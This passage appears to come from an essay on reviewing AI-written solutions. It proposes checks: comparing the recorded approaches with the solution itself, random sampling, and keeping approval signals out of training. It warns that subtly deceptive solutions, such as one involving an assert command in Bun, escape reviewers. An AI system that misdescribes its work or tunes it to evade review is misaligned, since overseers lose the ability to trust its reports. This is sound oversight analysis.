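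Comparing the recorded approaches with the solution itself, rather than with the system's description of it, would prevent the simplest cases. The random sample in step 3 would catch some others. Developers can also keep approval times and flags out of the system's training, so that it isn't rewarded for avoiding them.

These measures reduce the problem but do not remove it. The person making the comparison also has limited skill, and may not notice that a familiar-looking step works differently, as happened with the assert command in Bun. The six missed solutions in the numerical example are therefore probably the most dangerous of the 30, because they look most like something a competent person would have done.
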